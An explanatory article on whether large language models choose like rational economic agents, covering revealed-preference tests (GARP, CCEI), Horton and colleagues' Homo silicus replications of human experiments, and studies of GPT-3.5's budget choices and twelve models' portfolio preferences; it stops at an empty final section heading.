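# Homo silicus: testing whether language models behave like rational economic agents

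## What economists mean by a rational agent, and how a language model is tested

*Homo silicus* is a nickname for a large language model that stands in for a person in an economic experiment. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from an enormous body of text and produce a likely continuation of whatever text a user gives them. The economist John Horton coined the nickname in 2023. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) compares it with *Homo economicus*, the idealised agent of economic theory, who always chooses what best serves a fixed set of preferences. Economists have since run many of their classic experiments on language models. Some hope this will be a cheap way to learn about people. Others want to know whether the models themselves choose rationally, which matters if people are going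 to take their advice.

### Rationality as consistency

Economists call an agent rational if a single ranking of the options could account for all its choices. The agent need not be wise, well informed or kind. A miser can be rational in this sense, and so can someone who gives everything away. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, a study of more than a thousand Dutch adults, accept any consistent ranking, whatever its content. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, apply the same standard to a language model, but note that other researchers use the word more broadly to cover rules of thumb. Under the narrower definition, a model could pass every test of coherence and still have terrible beliefs and goals, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*.

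A *utility function* ranks an agent's options by assigning each one a number, higher for options the agent likes better. A rational agent picks the available option with the highest number. This definition doesn't assume that the agent computes anything, or that the numbers measure pleasure. Because numbers are ordered, the agent's preferences must be *transitive*, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

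The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. An agent that owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a trader a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then owns A again but has less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Gustafsson (2022) agrees in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent with foresight can avoid the simple pump, but builds another that works even on such an agent. The trader announces three offers in advance, and the game ends as soon as the agent accepts one. The first offer is to keep A but pay a small fee, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, since it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the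 fee, so the agent pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Andrews cites work from 2025 in which Chadwick and colleagues found that money pumps can exploit the circular rankings some language models give.

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory is *expected utility*. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total. Suppose its utility for money is the square root of the amount in dollars. A coin flip for 100 dollars or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while a sure 40 dollars has a utility of about 6.3. The agent takes the 40 dollars, even though the coin flip pays 50 on average. The theory allows any degree of this caution.

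A rational agent cannot break the axioms behind the theory. One axiom is transitivity. Another, independence, requires that an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z. People break the axioms in experiments, and economists disagree about whether the people or the axioms are at fault. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) observe that such violations cast doubt both on people's rationality and on independence as the standard for rational choice.

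### Reading preferences off purchases

Experimenters cannot observe an agent's ranking directly, so they infer it from behaviour, a method called *revealed preference*. If an agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, economists conclude that it likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, they conclude that it likes the first more, because it could have bought the second and had money left over to buy more.

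The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions among these inferences. If an agent's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of other purchases, that it likes X at least as well as Y, then it must never buy Y when X would have cost strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, in slightly different terms, that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function (continuous and rising with the quantity of each good) could have produced it.

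In a two-round example of the test, each agent has 100 points per round to spend on two goods, whose prices swap between rounds.

| Agent | Prices | Buys | Cost of its other bundle at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent agent, round 1 | 1 and 2 | (20, 40) | 80 |
| Inconsistent agent, round 2 | 2 and 1 | (40, 20) | 80 |
| Even splitter, round 1 | 1 and 2 | (50, 25) | 125 |
| Even splitter, round 2 | 2 and 1 | (25, 50) | 125 |

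In round 1, the inconsistent agent spent 100 points on (20, 40) when (40, 20) would have cost 80, revealing that it strictly prefers (20, 40). In round 2, it reveals the opposite preference. No utility function fits both purchases, so the choices violate GARP. Even without the theory, the agent's behavior looks wrong because it buys more of whichever good is more expensive. The even splitter spends half its points on each good. In each round, the bundle it buys in the other round would exceed its budget, so its choices don't contradict each other. The product of the two quantities is one utility function that would lead to exactly these choices.

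An agent either passes or fails GARP, and one accidental choice is enough to fail. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI, grades the failure on a scale from 0 to 1. It shrinks every budget by the same factor when calculating what the agent could have afforded, and the CCEI is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. With budgets at 90 percent, the inconsistent agent has a notional 90 points and its other bundle, at 80, is still strictly cheaper, so the contradiction remains. At 80 percent, the other bundle costs exactly the notional budget, so neither bundle is strictly better than the other. GARP then holds, and the agent's CCEI is 0.8.

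Many economists read a CCEI of 0.8 as meaning that the agent wastes 20 percent of its money, and Choi and colleagues treat the shortfall from 1 as an upper bound on waste. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) objects that waste has to be measured against a level of satisfaction that the agent could have reached for less, and that an agent who fails GARP has no utility function to define that level. In the example above, buying each bundle in the other round would have provided the same goods for 160 points instead of 200, a saving of 20 percent. But Echenique constructs a different pair of purchases, also with a CCEI of 0.8, where the same swap saves 35 percent.

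Echenique recommends a more careful reading, from Polisson and Quah (2024), *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. For any well-behaved utility function we attribute to the agent, it could have done as well in at least one round while spending about 20 percent less. For at least one such function, it could not have saved materially more than that in any round.

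The index also doesn't measure how often an agent contradicts itself. Echenique imagines two shoppers who switch between the same two sets of tastes, one in a single round out of ten and the other in every second round, and both score 0.8.

So a CCEI has to be compared with a benchmark. Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each and found an average of 0.881. Simulated subjects who chose at random from similar budgets averaged 0.659. On a test like that, 0.8 is under two-thirds of the way from the random average to the human one. Economists often treat 0.95 as the threshold for near-rationality, but Choi and colleagues call that threshold purely subjective. The random benchmark also helps identify tests that are too easy. If the budget lines never cross, even a random chooser passes.

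A perfect score does not guarantee good choices either. In the Dutch experiment, subjects divided points between two accounts, and the computer paid out one of them, chosen at random with equal odds. Someone who always put everything into the first account would satisfy GARP, since they might care only about that account. But they would often be buying the more expensive of two equally likely payoffs, which is a mistake for anyone who just wants money. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror image, in which the two accounts and their prices were swapped, and recomputed the CCEI. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

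### Turning a model into a subject

A human subject comes to an experiment with preferences, money and memories. When the subject is a language model, the researcher has to write most of this into the *prompt*, the text that the model receives. The prompt describes the situation, the options and the format of the answer. It may also contain a *persona*, which tells the model whom to act as or what to care about, such as "You only care about your own payoff". Horton and colleagues compare this to an old practice in experimental economics, in which the experimenter gives a subject a card saying that a widget costs them 15 tokens to make.

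The researcher also sets the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. A model computes a probability for each possible next word. At temperature zero it should pick the most likely word every time. At higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Each separate request to a model, or call, includes no record of earlier calls unless the researcher pastes them in. The researcher can therefore send one question a hundred times and treat the replies as coming from a hundred independent participants. The researcher can also give the same participant every version of a question without revealing the manipulation, which people would probably spot. A GARP test needs many choices from one subject, so the unit of observation is a whole series of choices. Chen and colleagues, who gave budgets to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, sent 25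 rounds without interruption, counted them as one observation and repeated the series 100 times in each of four settings.

A hundred calls to a language model are draws from one model, not responses from a hundred people. More calls give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to that prompt, but the result may not generalize to other models or wordings. In response to the worry that a single model yields only one observation, Horton and colleagues argue that there is one *Homo economicus* but many *Homo silici*, because personas, temperature and the choice of underlying model all produce variation. Only data from people can show whether that variation resembles the variety among real people.

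Personas also complicate tests of consistency. A model that plays a miser in one call and a philanthropist in the next should contradict itself, so Andrews advises researchers to fix one role for each batch of questions and look for contradictions only within that batch. Because calls cost little, a researcher can keep rewording a prompt until the answers look right. Horton and colleagues recommend reporting results for many variants of the prompt and publishing the code.

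### Predicting people and choosing rationally

Researchers in this field ask whether a model predicts what people do and whether the model itself chooses rationally, and they often confuse the two questions. Since people often fall short of economic rationality, a good result on one question can be a bad result on the other. In the Dutch experiment, more than three-quarters of the subjects violated GARP at least once. A model that never violated it would be more rational than most of the subjects, but a poor stand-in for the Dutch public. People also tend to favour whichever option a question describes as the current arrangement, so a model that does the same is responding as people do but choosing irrationally.

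Horton and colleagues say they are addressing the first question. They want to use models to understand humans, and they expect to confirm any finding with human subjects afterwards. For that purpose, a mistake that people also make counts as a success. Chen and colleagues address the second question. They score the model against GARP and use human subjects only for comparison.

Their prompt somewhat blurs this distinction, though, because it asks the model both to act as "a human decision maker" and to choose the solutions it likes most. A model that followed the first instruction literally would reproduce human mistakes, and its CCEI would reflect its imitation of a person as much as its own consistency.

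The choice of task matters as much as the wording. If most people already choose as *Homo economicus* would, a model that gives the same answer could be imitating people or choosing rationally. Researchers can distinguish the two only with tasks on which people reliably make mistakes.

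## Re-running human experiments with language models as the subjects

Horton wrote the first *Homo silicus* paper alone in 2023, running four experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3 for about 50 dollars in total. Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning later joined him, and in their February 2026 revision the three moved the GPT-3 results to an appendix, repeated the experiments on newer models and added a fifth experiment. They disclose that Horton advises Anthropic, whose Claude models appear in the experiments, and that all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which hosts their software and code. The models they name, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current, and newer ones may behave differently.

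### Dividing money between two people

In 2002 the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published a set of games about sharing money. In the simplest ones, Person B chooses between two allocations and Person A has no say. Horton and colleagues gave six of these games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, 100 times each. They ran every game without a persona, and then with personas that told the model to care only about the total payoff, only about fairness or only about its own payoff.

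| Game | Left (A gets, B gets) | Right (A gets, B gets) | People choosing Left | Total-payoff persona should choose | Fairness persona should choose | Own-payoff persona should choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 52% | Right | Left | Left |
| Barc8 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 67% | Right | Right | Left |
| Berk15 | 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 27% | Right | Right | Left |
| Berk23 | 800, 200 | 0, 0 | 100% | Left | Right | Left |
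| Berk26 | 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 78% | Either | Right | Left |
| Berk29 | 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 31% | Right | Left | Either |

Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from people and from one another. Llama 3 tended to favor its own payoff, while the other three tended to favor the larger combined payoff. With a persona, the models nearly always made the choice that the persona implied. One exception was Berk23, where the "fair" option leaves both players with nothing. Llama 3 and DeepSeek did not choose it even when told to care only about fairness.

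A model that follows an instruction to be selfish doesn't tell us much about people. Horton and colleagues therefore looked for the mix of the three personas that best matched the human choices. They chose each persona's share of the simulated population to minimise the squared gap between the simulated and human percentages. For GPT-4o the best mix was 37 percent total payoff, 10 percent fairness and 53 percent own payoff. In Barc8 only the own-payoff persona should choose Left, so this mix predicts that about 53 percent will choose it, compared with 67 percent of people.

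The paper's text gives the human share choosing Left in Berk29 as 68 percent, but its figure shows 31 percent. The figure is correct, since in Horton's 2023 version 31 percent chose Left and 68 percent chose Right. The mistake probably didn't affect the calculation, because the published shares are consistent with 31 percent and hard to get from 68.

They then tried the mixtures on six two-stage games from the same 2002 study, in which Person A either accepts a given allocation or lets Person B choose between two others. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with the mixtures, which means the typical error fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31. Of the 48 comparisons (six games, two roles, four models), the mixture brought the results closer to people's choices in 28 and moved them further away in 12, including two by 42 percentage points.

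An error of 0.094 is still large. If the true percentages were spread evenly between 0 and 100, guessing 50 percent every time would give an error of about 0.083. Part of the improvement may come just from replacing near-unanimous answers with divided ones, which any mixture of opposed personas would do.

The shares are also a poor guide to human motives. For three of the four models, the best mixture contained no fairness persona, whereas Horton's 2023 fit with GPT-3, which used the same human data, assigned about 15 percent of the population to that persona. Horton and colleagues agree that it would be too strong to conclude that people really are such mixtures.

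### Lotteries without risk

People tend to overvalue a small chance of winning money and undervalue a large one. They also tend to pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss and too little to avoid a likely one. Prospect theory, the best-known account of choice under risk, explains this fourfold pattern by how people perceive probabilities, gains and losses. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked whether the pattern also appears when there is no risk.

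Oprea's subjects saw descriptions of 100 closed boxes, some containing $25 and the rest nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the "mirror" version, it opened all the boxes and paid the average. If ten boxes contain $25, the mirror pays exactly $2.50, so that is what it is worth. Oprea found that people misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries. He concluded that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of working out what a complicated object is worth.

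Horton and colleagues gave both versions to five models, with 50 dollars at stake and 19 different probabilities. To vary mental ability, which is hard to do with people, they used three personas ("you are very bad at math", "you are average at math" and "you are a mathematical genius") and a condition with no persona. For each set of boxes, the model had to name the guaranteed amount it rated as equally good.

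The two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, showed the fourfold pattern strongly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the expected value at every probability, but they too produced the pattern when told they were very bad at math. In every case, models showed the pattern for both lotteries and mirrors or for neither.

Horton and colleagues think this supports Oprea's view but does not prove it. The human result is disputed, however. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and found that 75 percent of his subjects had made errors on the comprehension questions. The other 25 percent mostly valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

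One of the four critics set out the case on the blog Data Colada and added an argument about noise. The correct value of a 10 percent chance of 25 dollars is near the bottom of the answer scale, so a careless answer will usually be too high, while a careless answer for a 90 percent chance will usually be too low. Careless answers therefore produce the same pattern that prospect theory predicts. About 21 percent of Oprea's subjects gave answers that made no sense, such as valuing a 10 percent chance above a 90 percent chance of the same prize, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

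Oprea (2025) answers in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that error rates fell sharply as they went along. He also shows that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among subjects who made no errors, the *average* valuation of mirrors still departs from the expected value in the direction of prospect theory, and people who misvalue mirrors more also misvalue lotteries more.

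The reply is weaker than it seems, because averages are especially sensitive to the noise the critics describe, and someone who answers carelessly on mirrors will probably do so on lotteries too. Data Colada reports a newer experiment by George Wu, one of the critics, in which people chose between two options, so random answers would push every result towards an even split. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Part of the disagreement is about words, since Oprea counts some of what his critics call measurement error as a response to complexity.

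The models' errors appeared mainly under the "very bad at math" persona, and Horton and colleagues argue from this that the models probably weren't confusing mirrors with lotteries. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a person who is very bad at math might well misread the instructions or guess near the middle of the scale, and a model imitating such a person could do the same. The dispute is about the careful human subjects, who priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts, and no model behaved like them. Horton and colleagues accept that only human data can resolve the dispute.

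### Memorised results

The obvious worry about all these experiments is that the models were trained on the original studies. Horton tested this in 2023 by prompting GPT-3 for the share of people who chose Left in four of the Charness and Rabin games. Its answers were 59, 57, 43 and 16 percent, but the true figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52 percent. Horton and colleagues add that models without personas choose differently from people in these games, even though the study is almost certainly in their training data.

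So the models weren't reciting numbers, but they could still have learned the general finding, which would be enough to reproduce the results of some experiments. One of these tested status quo bias, the preference for the current arrangement. Horton and colleagues asked five models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and presented each of four splits as the existing one. All five models favoured the existing split. The coefficients ranged from 0.316 for GPT-4o to 0.931 for GPT-4, which means that labelling an option as the status quo multiplied its odds against an otherwise identical one by about 1.4 and 2.5 respectively. The scenario comes from the 1988 paper that introduced the term "status quo bias", so a model could easily have learned what people do in it.

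Horton and colleagues tried harder to rule out memorisation in their experiment on fair pricing. In a 1986 survey, 82 percent of people said it was unfair or very unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 political personas from socialist to libertarian and varied the new price. Left-wing personas objected more, and larger increases drew more objections. They then translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write twenty variants, ten with other goods and settings and ten meant to reverse the result.

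The overall pattern survived, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the original wording, but there were exceptions. In the translated version, liberal personas found the increases slightly fairer than conservative ones did. In 2023, with GPT-3, conservative personas had called every increase unfair while moderates accepted the smaller ones. A model can learn from almost any newspaper that socialists dislike price gouging, so the variants can't show whether it has learned anything about people beyond the stereotype.

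### Unstated assumptions

George Gui and Olivier Toubia raised a different objection in 2023. When a researcher changes one fact in a prompt, the model may respond as if facts the prompt leaves out had changed too. If a prompt doubles the price of a coffee, for example, the model may respond as if the café were fancier. The researcher then can't tell whether a change in the answer came from the price or the café.

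Horton and colleagues found an effect of this kind in their own hiring experiment. They asked 43 models to hire one of two dishwashers, one with a year's experience and one with none, with or without a minimum wage of 15 dollars an hour. The minimum wage forced cheaper applicants to ask for more, which made experienced applicants relatively cheaper. In the real labour market Horton had studied, employers responded by hiring more productive workers. The models also hired workers with more experience, by about one month on average. When the prompt mentioned that the typical wage was 12 dollars, the increase was about three months.

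They reply that people fill gaps too. A human manager who doesn't know the going rate would probably guess it from what the applicants ask for. On this view, the simulation correctly measures the effect of changing the prompt, and the open question, as with any laboratory experiment, is whether the result carries over to other settings.

The reply works if the model fills the gaps as people would, but a researcher using the model in place of people doesn't know whether it does. One added sentence about the going wage tripled the effect on experience. Without human data, the researcher can't tell which of the two estimates is closer to what employers would do. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it was the same with and without the sentence.

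### Choosing the prompt

Horton doubted in 2023 that preregistration would stop researchers from searching for a prompt that gives the result they want, since a simulation costs about a dollar and takes 30 seconds. He and his colleagues instead rely on testing variants of the prompt and publishing their code. Other researchers can use the code to check the prompts in the paper, but they can't see any that were tried and discarded.

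A better safeguard is to fix the prompts first and then test them against how people play a game the model has never seen. Manning and Horton (2025) did this in *General Social Agents*. The same financial interests apply to this paper and *Homo silicus*, so this isn't an independent test, but they preregistered the experiments.

The first experiment used a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 shekels. Each gets what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A player who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20. A player who expects the opponent to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. In the original study, 62 percent of people asked for 17 or 18, and 12 percent asked for 19. GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 percent of its attempts.

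Gao and colleagues had already found the same strong preference for 19 in various language models. According to Manning and Horton, it persisted when Gao's team varied the prompts, gave the models demographic profiles and even trained them further. This suggests that telling a model its age and sex may not make it choose like a person of that description.

Manning and Horton instead wrote ten personas, most of which described how many steps ahead the player thinks, and fitted a mixture of them to the human answers. A persona reading "You are Homo Economicus" received no weight. They measured the fit with a divergence score, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution. The score fell from 2.7 to 0.3 on the game used for fitting, and from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28 on two variants that weren't.

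They also showed that a prompt can fit the original game and still mislead about its variants. They fitted a mixture of personas that each always pick one number, and it matched the original answers perfectly but did worse on both variants than GPT-4o with no persona. A mixture of historical figures, with 89 percent of the weight on Julius Caesar, barely fitted even the original game.

For the main test, the researchers varied the rules of the game to define 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They had built the mixture of personas months before they designed these games. On average, the mixture gave about 1.5 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o without personas did. It also beat the game-theoretic equilibrium by a factor of 1.38. It beat a standard behavioural model, which also assumes that people think different numbers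 of steps ahead, by a factor of 1.48.

This is the best answer to the memorisation objection, because the model can't have read results for games that didn't exist. It also deals with prompt selection, at least for this mixture. But it supports only a fairly narrow claim, that the mixture predicts better than its rivals on average across one family of number-picking games. Three players per game are too few to show how well it predicts any particular game.

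### Simulation as theory

Horton and colleagues argue that a simulation can be useful before anyone has confirmed its findings with real people, because running one resembles economic theory more than data collection. They imagine an economist who wonders why large firms pay more than small ones. She writes a model with perfect competition, finds that it predicts no difference, adds a new mechanism and tries again. With *Homo silicus*, she could describe a job seeker comparing a start-up with a large company and see which factors the agent mentions. If it mentions the risk of layoffs, she has a factor to measure.

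A prompt is also more flexible than an equation. Charness and Rabin described Person B's preferences with the formula

U = (ρr + σs) × A's payoff + (1 − ρr − σs) × B's payoff

Here r is 1 when B gets at least as much as A, and s is 1 when B gets no more than A. Otherwise each is 0. Charness and Rabin estimated ρ and σ from their data to measure how much B cares about A in each case. The formula has no term for a third player or for friendship between the two players, though a prompt can include either in one sentence.

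Readers can follow each step of an equation from the assumptions to the conclusion, but they can't do this with a language model. Horton and colleagues recognise the value of this transparency when they discuss older computer simulations, which economists distrusted because the researcher programmed the agents and then reported what they did. They say Thomas Schelling's 1971 model was an exception because its rules were so simple that readers could see there was no trick. They see it as an advantage of *Homo silicus* that the researcher doesn't fully control it. That does make it harder to rig, but it also means that nobody can say exactly why it gave a particular answer. A surprising result might be an insight about people or a quirk of the model, so it is best to treat it as a hunch to test.

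Horton and colleagues expect simulations to do best in settings that people write about a lot online, and when the personas have already predicted human behaviour in a similar task. Neither condition guarantees accuracy in a new setting. They say researchers need some human data to draw firm conclusions about people, citing *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2025) by Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan. Manning and Horton cite the same work for a stricter requirement, that a formal guarantee based on existing data would need human results that played no part in building the model. They consider this impossible to meet in practice.

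Fresh human data avoid the problem, and simulations can then make estimates from a small sample more precise. Suppose a researcher surveys 200 people and simulates those 200 along with 5,000 others. The researcher estimates the model's average error by comparing the real and simulated answers of the 200, then subtracts that error from the simulated average for the 5,000. If the 200 are a random sample of the population of interest, the corrected figure is right on average even when the model is biased. Simulated answers add little if the model predicts people poorly, but the better it predicts them, the more precise the estimate and the fewer human subjects the researcher needs.

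## Testing whether a model's choices are consistent with one another

A researcher can test whether a model chooses rationally by checking only that its choices are consistent with one another, without knowing what people would choose. Chen and colleagues ran the first such test on GPT in 2023, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. That model is long out of date, but the experiment illustrates how hard it is to interpret a high consistency score.

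### GPT-3.5 on a budget

In each round, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. The goods came from four domains: risk (two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal odds), time (money today and money in a month), social (money for the model and money for a stranger), and food (meat and tomatoes). Chen and colleagues also gave the tasks to 347 Americans.

They then changed the presentation in two ways. The first change reversed how prices were quoted, so that a standard price such as "every 1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "every 1.25 points returns 1 dollar". The second replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options from the same budget. The table gives the average CCEI in each case.

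| Domain | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of its 100 series, depending on the domain. The share of people who did so ranged from under half for food to almost four-fifths for time. The test was hard enough to detect inconsistent choices, since simulated subjects who chose at random almost always violated GARP, with an average score of about 0.72.

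Reversing the prices cut GPT-3.5's score by 0.154 on average and people's by 0.027. Using the list of options cut GPT-3.5's score by 0.147 and people's by 0.009. In the social domain with reversed prices, GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than random choice. But it had correctly answered comprehension questions about the payoffs in every version, so it could do the arithmetic when asked.

Raising the temperature made little difference to the scores, although at the highest setting GPT-3.5 gave no valid answer about 10 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also told the model to act as a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary or a college education, and an Asian or an African American decision maker. None of these personas significantly changed its consistency or its estimated preferences. The researchers find this reassuring about bias, but it is a problem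 for anyone hoping to use the model as *Homo silicus*, because GPT-3.5 managed its budget just as well when told to act as a young child as when told to act as a college graduate.

Andrews cites 2025 work by Wen, which found that giving models professional roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made them violate GARP substantially more.

The 100 series were also so alike that, for practical purposes, the experiment had one artificial subject. Chen and colleagues built synthetic subjects by drawing each one's 25 choices at random from the pool of real ones. At least 95 percent of the synthetic subjects built from different people's choices violated GARP, as one would expect when tastes are mixed, compared with only 8 to 26 percent of those built from GPT-3.5's series.

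### Simple rules with perfect scores

An agent that always spends half its points on each good would also score 1, so a high CCEI is no evidence of deliberation. GPT-3.5 was doing something else, however. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters, a weight α on one of the goods and a curvature ρ. When the two goods have equal weight (α = 0.5), the function implies

quantity of A / quantity of B = (price of A / price of B)^(−1/(1 − ρ))

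With ρ = 0, this is the half-and-half rule, and an agent buys half as much of A relative to B when A's relative price doubles. With ρ = 0.5, the exponent is −2, so the agent buys a quarter as much. GPT-3.5's estimated α was almost exactly 0.5, and its estimated ρ was between 0.466 and 0.520 in the four domains, so it responded to prices more strongly than the half-and-half rule would.

But another equally simple rule fits these estimates, which is to divide the points in proportion to the returns quoted in the question. The formula amounts to this rule when α and ρ are both 0.5. If asset A returns 0.8 dollars per point and asset B returns 0.2, the agent puts 80 points into A and 20 into B. Someone who maximises the expected square root of their winnings would choose the same split as a program that copied the ratio of the two numbers in the question, so both would get the same result on a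 GARP test.

Copying seems the likelier explanation, because the model's ρ was near 0.5 in every domain. An agent would be unlikely to trade off two assets, two dates, two people and two foods at the same rate. The human estimates ranged from 0.330 for sharing money to 0.981 for choosing between money now and money later.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that GPT-3.5 may have chosen closer to an equal split when prices were reversed because the format was unfamiliar and phrases like "50-50 split" are common in text about dividing things. This can't fully explain the results, because a strict equal split of points satisfies GARP and would have scored 1, with a correlation of −1 between relative prices and relative quantities. The actual average correlations ran from −0.499 for food to +0.267 for the social domain, where GPT-3.5 tended to buy more of whatever was expensive.

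Copying the price ratio doesn't explain the fall in scores either. If a dollar costs 1.25 points from A and 5 points from B, a model that copies the ratio puts 20 points into A and 80 into B, which buys 16 dollars from each. Always buying equal quantities satisfies GARP, so the low scores mean that GPT-3.5 didn't stick to any one such rule. It may have been switching between several.

### Portfolio choices in a single letter

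In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models that were available in June 2026, some already two years old. Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies). The model had to reply with one letter, A or B, without reasoning first.

This format makes it possible to measure how strongly a model prefers an option. Before it produces a word, a language model computes a score u for every candidate, and the scores and the temperature τ determine the probabilities:

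P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ)

Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe human choices, where u is a utility they have to estimate. Buchanan and Foster could read u directly for the seven models with public weights, but relied mostly on repeated answers for the five proprietary models.

The researchers checked six axioms. All twelve models satisfied monotonicity, preferring a portfolio with a higher return and less risk to one that was worse on both counts. All twelve also satisfied continuity, moving from rejecting a portfolio to preferring it as the researchers gradually improved it. Completeness required a model to reply with one of the listed letters, and most did so nearly always. The table shows the results for the other three axioms, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and each model's estimated risk aversion.

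| Model | Treats identical portfolios equally | Transitivity | Unaffected by a worse third option | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
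| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

Transitivity was high almost everywhere. The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. At that score, when the model chose A over B and B over C, it did not choose A over C about one time in seven.

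The first column shows the effect of order. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, most models picked the same letter nearly every time. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm, because the portfolios are identical. But order can decide the answer when two portfolios are merely close. For the transitivity and monotonicity scores, Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and averaged out this effect, so the scores don't reflect the bias a user gets when asking only once.

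The third option was a portfolio worse than both of the others. The axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives says that adding it should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. No model fully satisfied the axiom. This failure is milder than it sounds, because an agent that is rational in the sense of maximising utility only has to keep the same ranking, and a shift in the odds usually doesn't change the ranking.

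The index also penalises models with strong preferences, because it measures how far the odds move, and they have further to move in a decisive model. Gemma 4 does worst on the index and Llama 3.1 (8B) does best, but one extra percentage point of return moves Gemma 4's scores almost forty times as much as Llama's. A typical disturbance has the same effect as a change in return of very roughly 2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4 for Llama, which makes Llama the more distractible of the two on that measure.

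All twelve models were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is worth

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where β is the risk aversion in the table. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 35. The formula favours the second if β is below about 0.0049. GPT-4o mini should therefore take the risky portfolio and GPT-4o the safe one, though both come from the same company and the user has told neither of them how much risk to take.

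A developer can change this attitude. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned (further trained) two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B), aiming for a β of 0.0001 in the first and 0.0045 in the second. On questions not used in training, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals. Their own standard errors contradict this, but the misses are small. The training also penalised favouring one letter, and that bias almost vanished. The effect of the third option shrank slightly in the first version and grew in the second.

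### Letting the model reason

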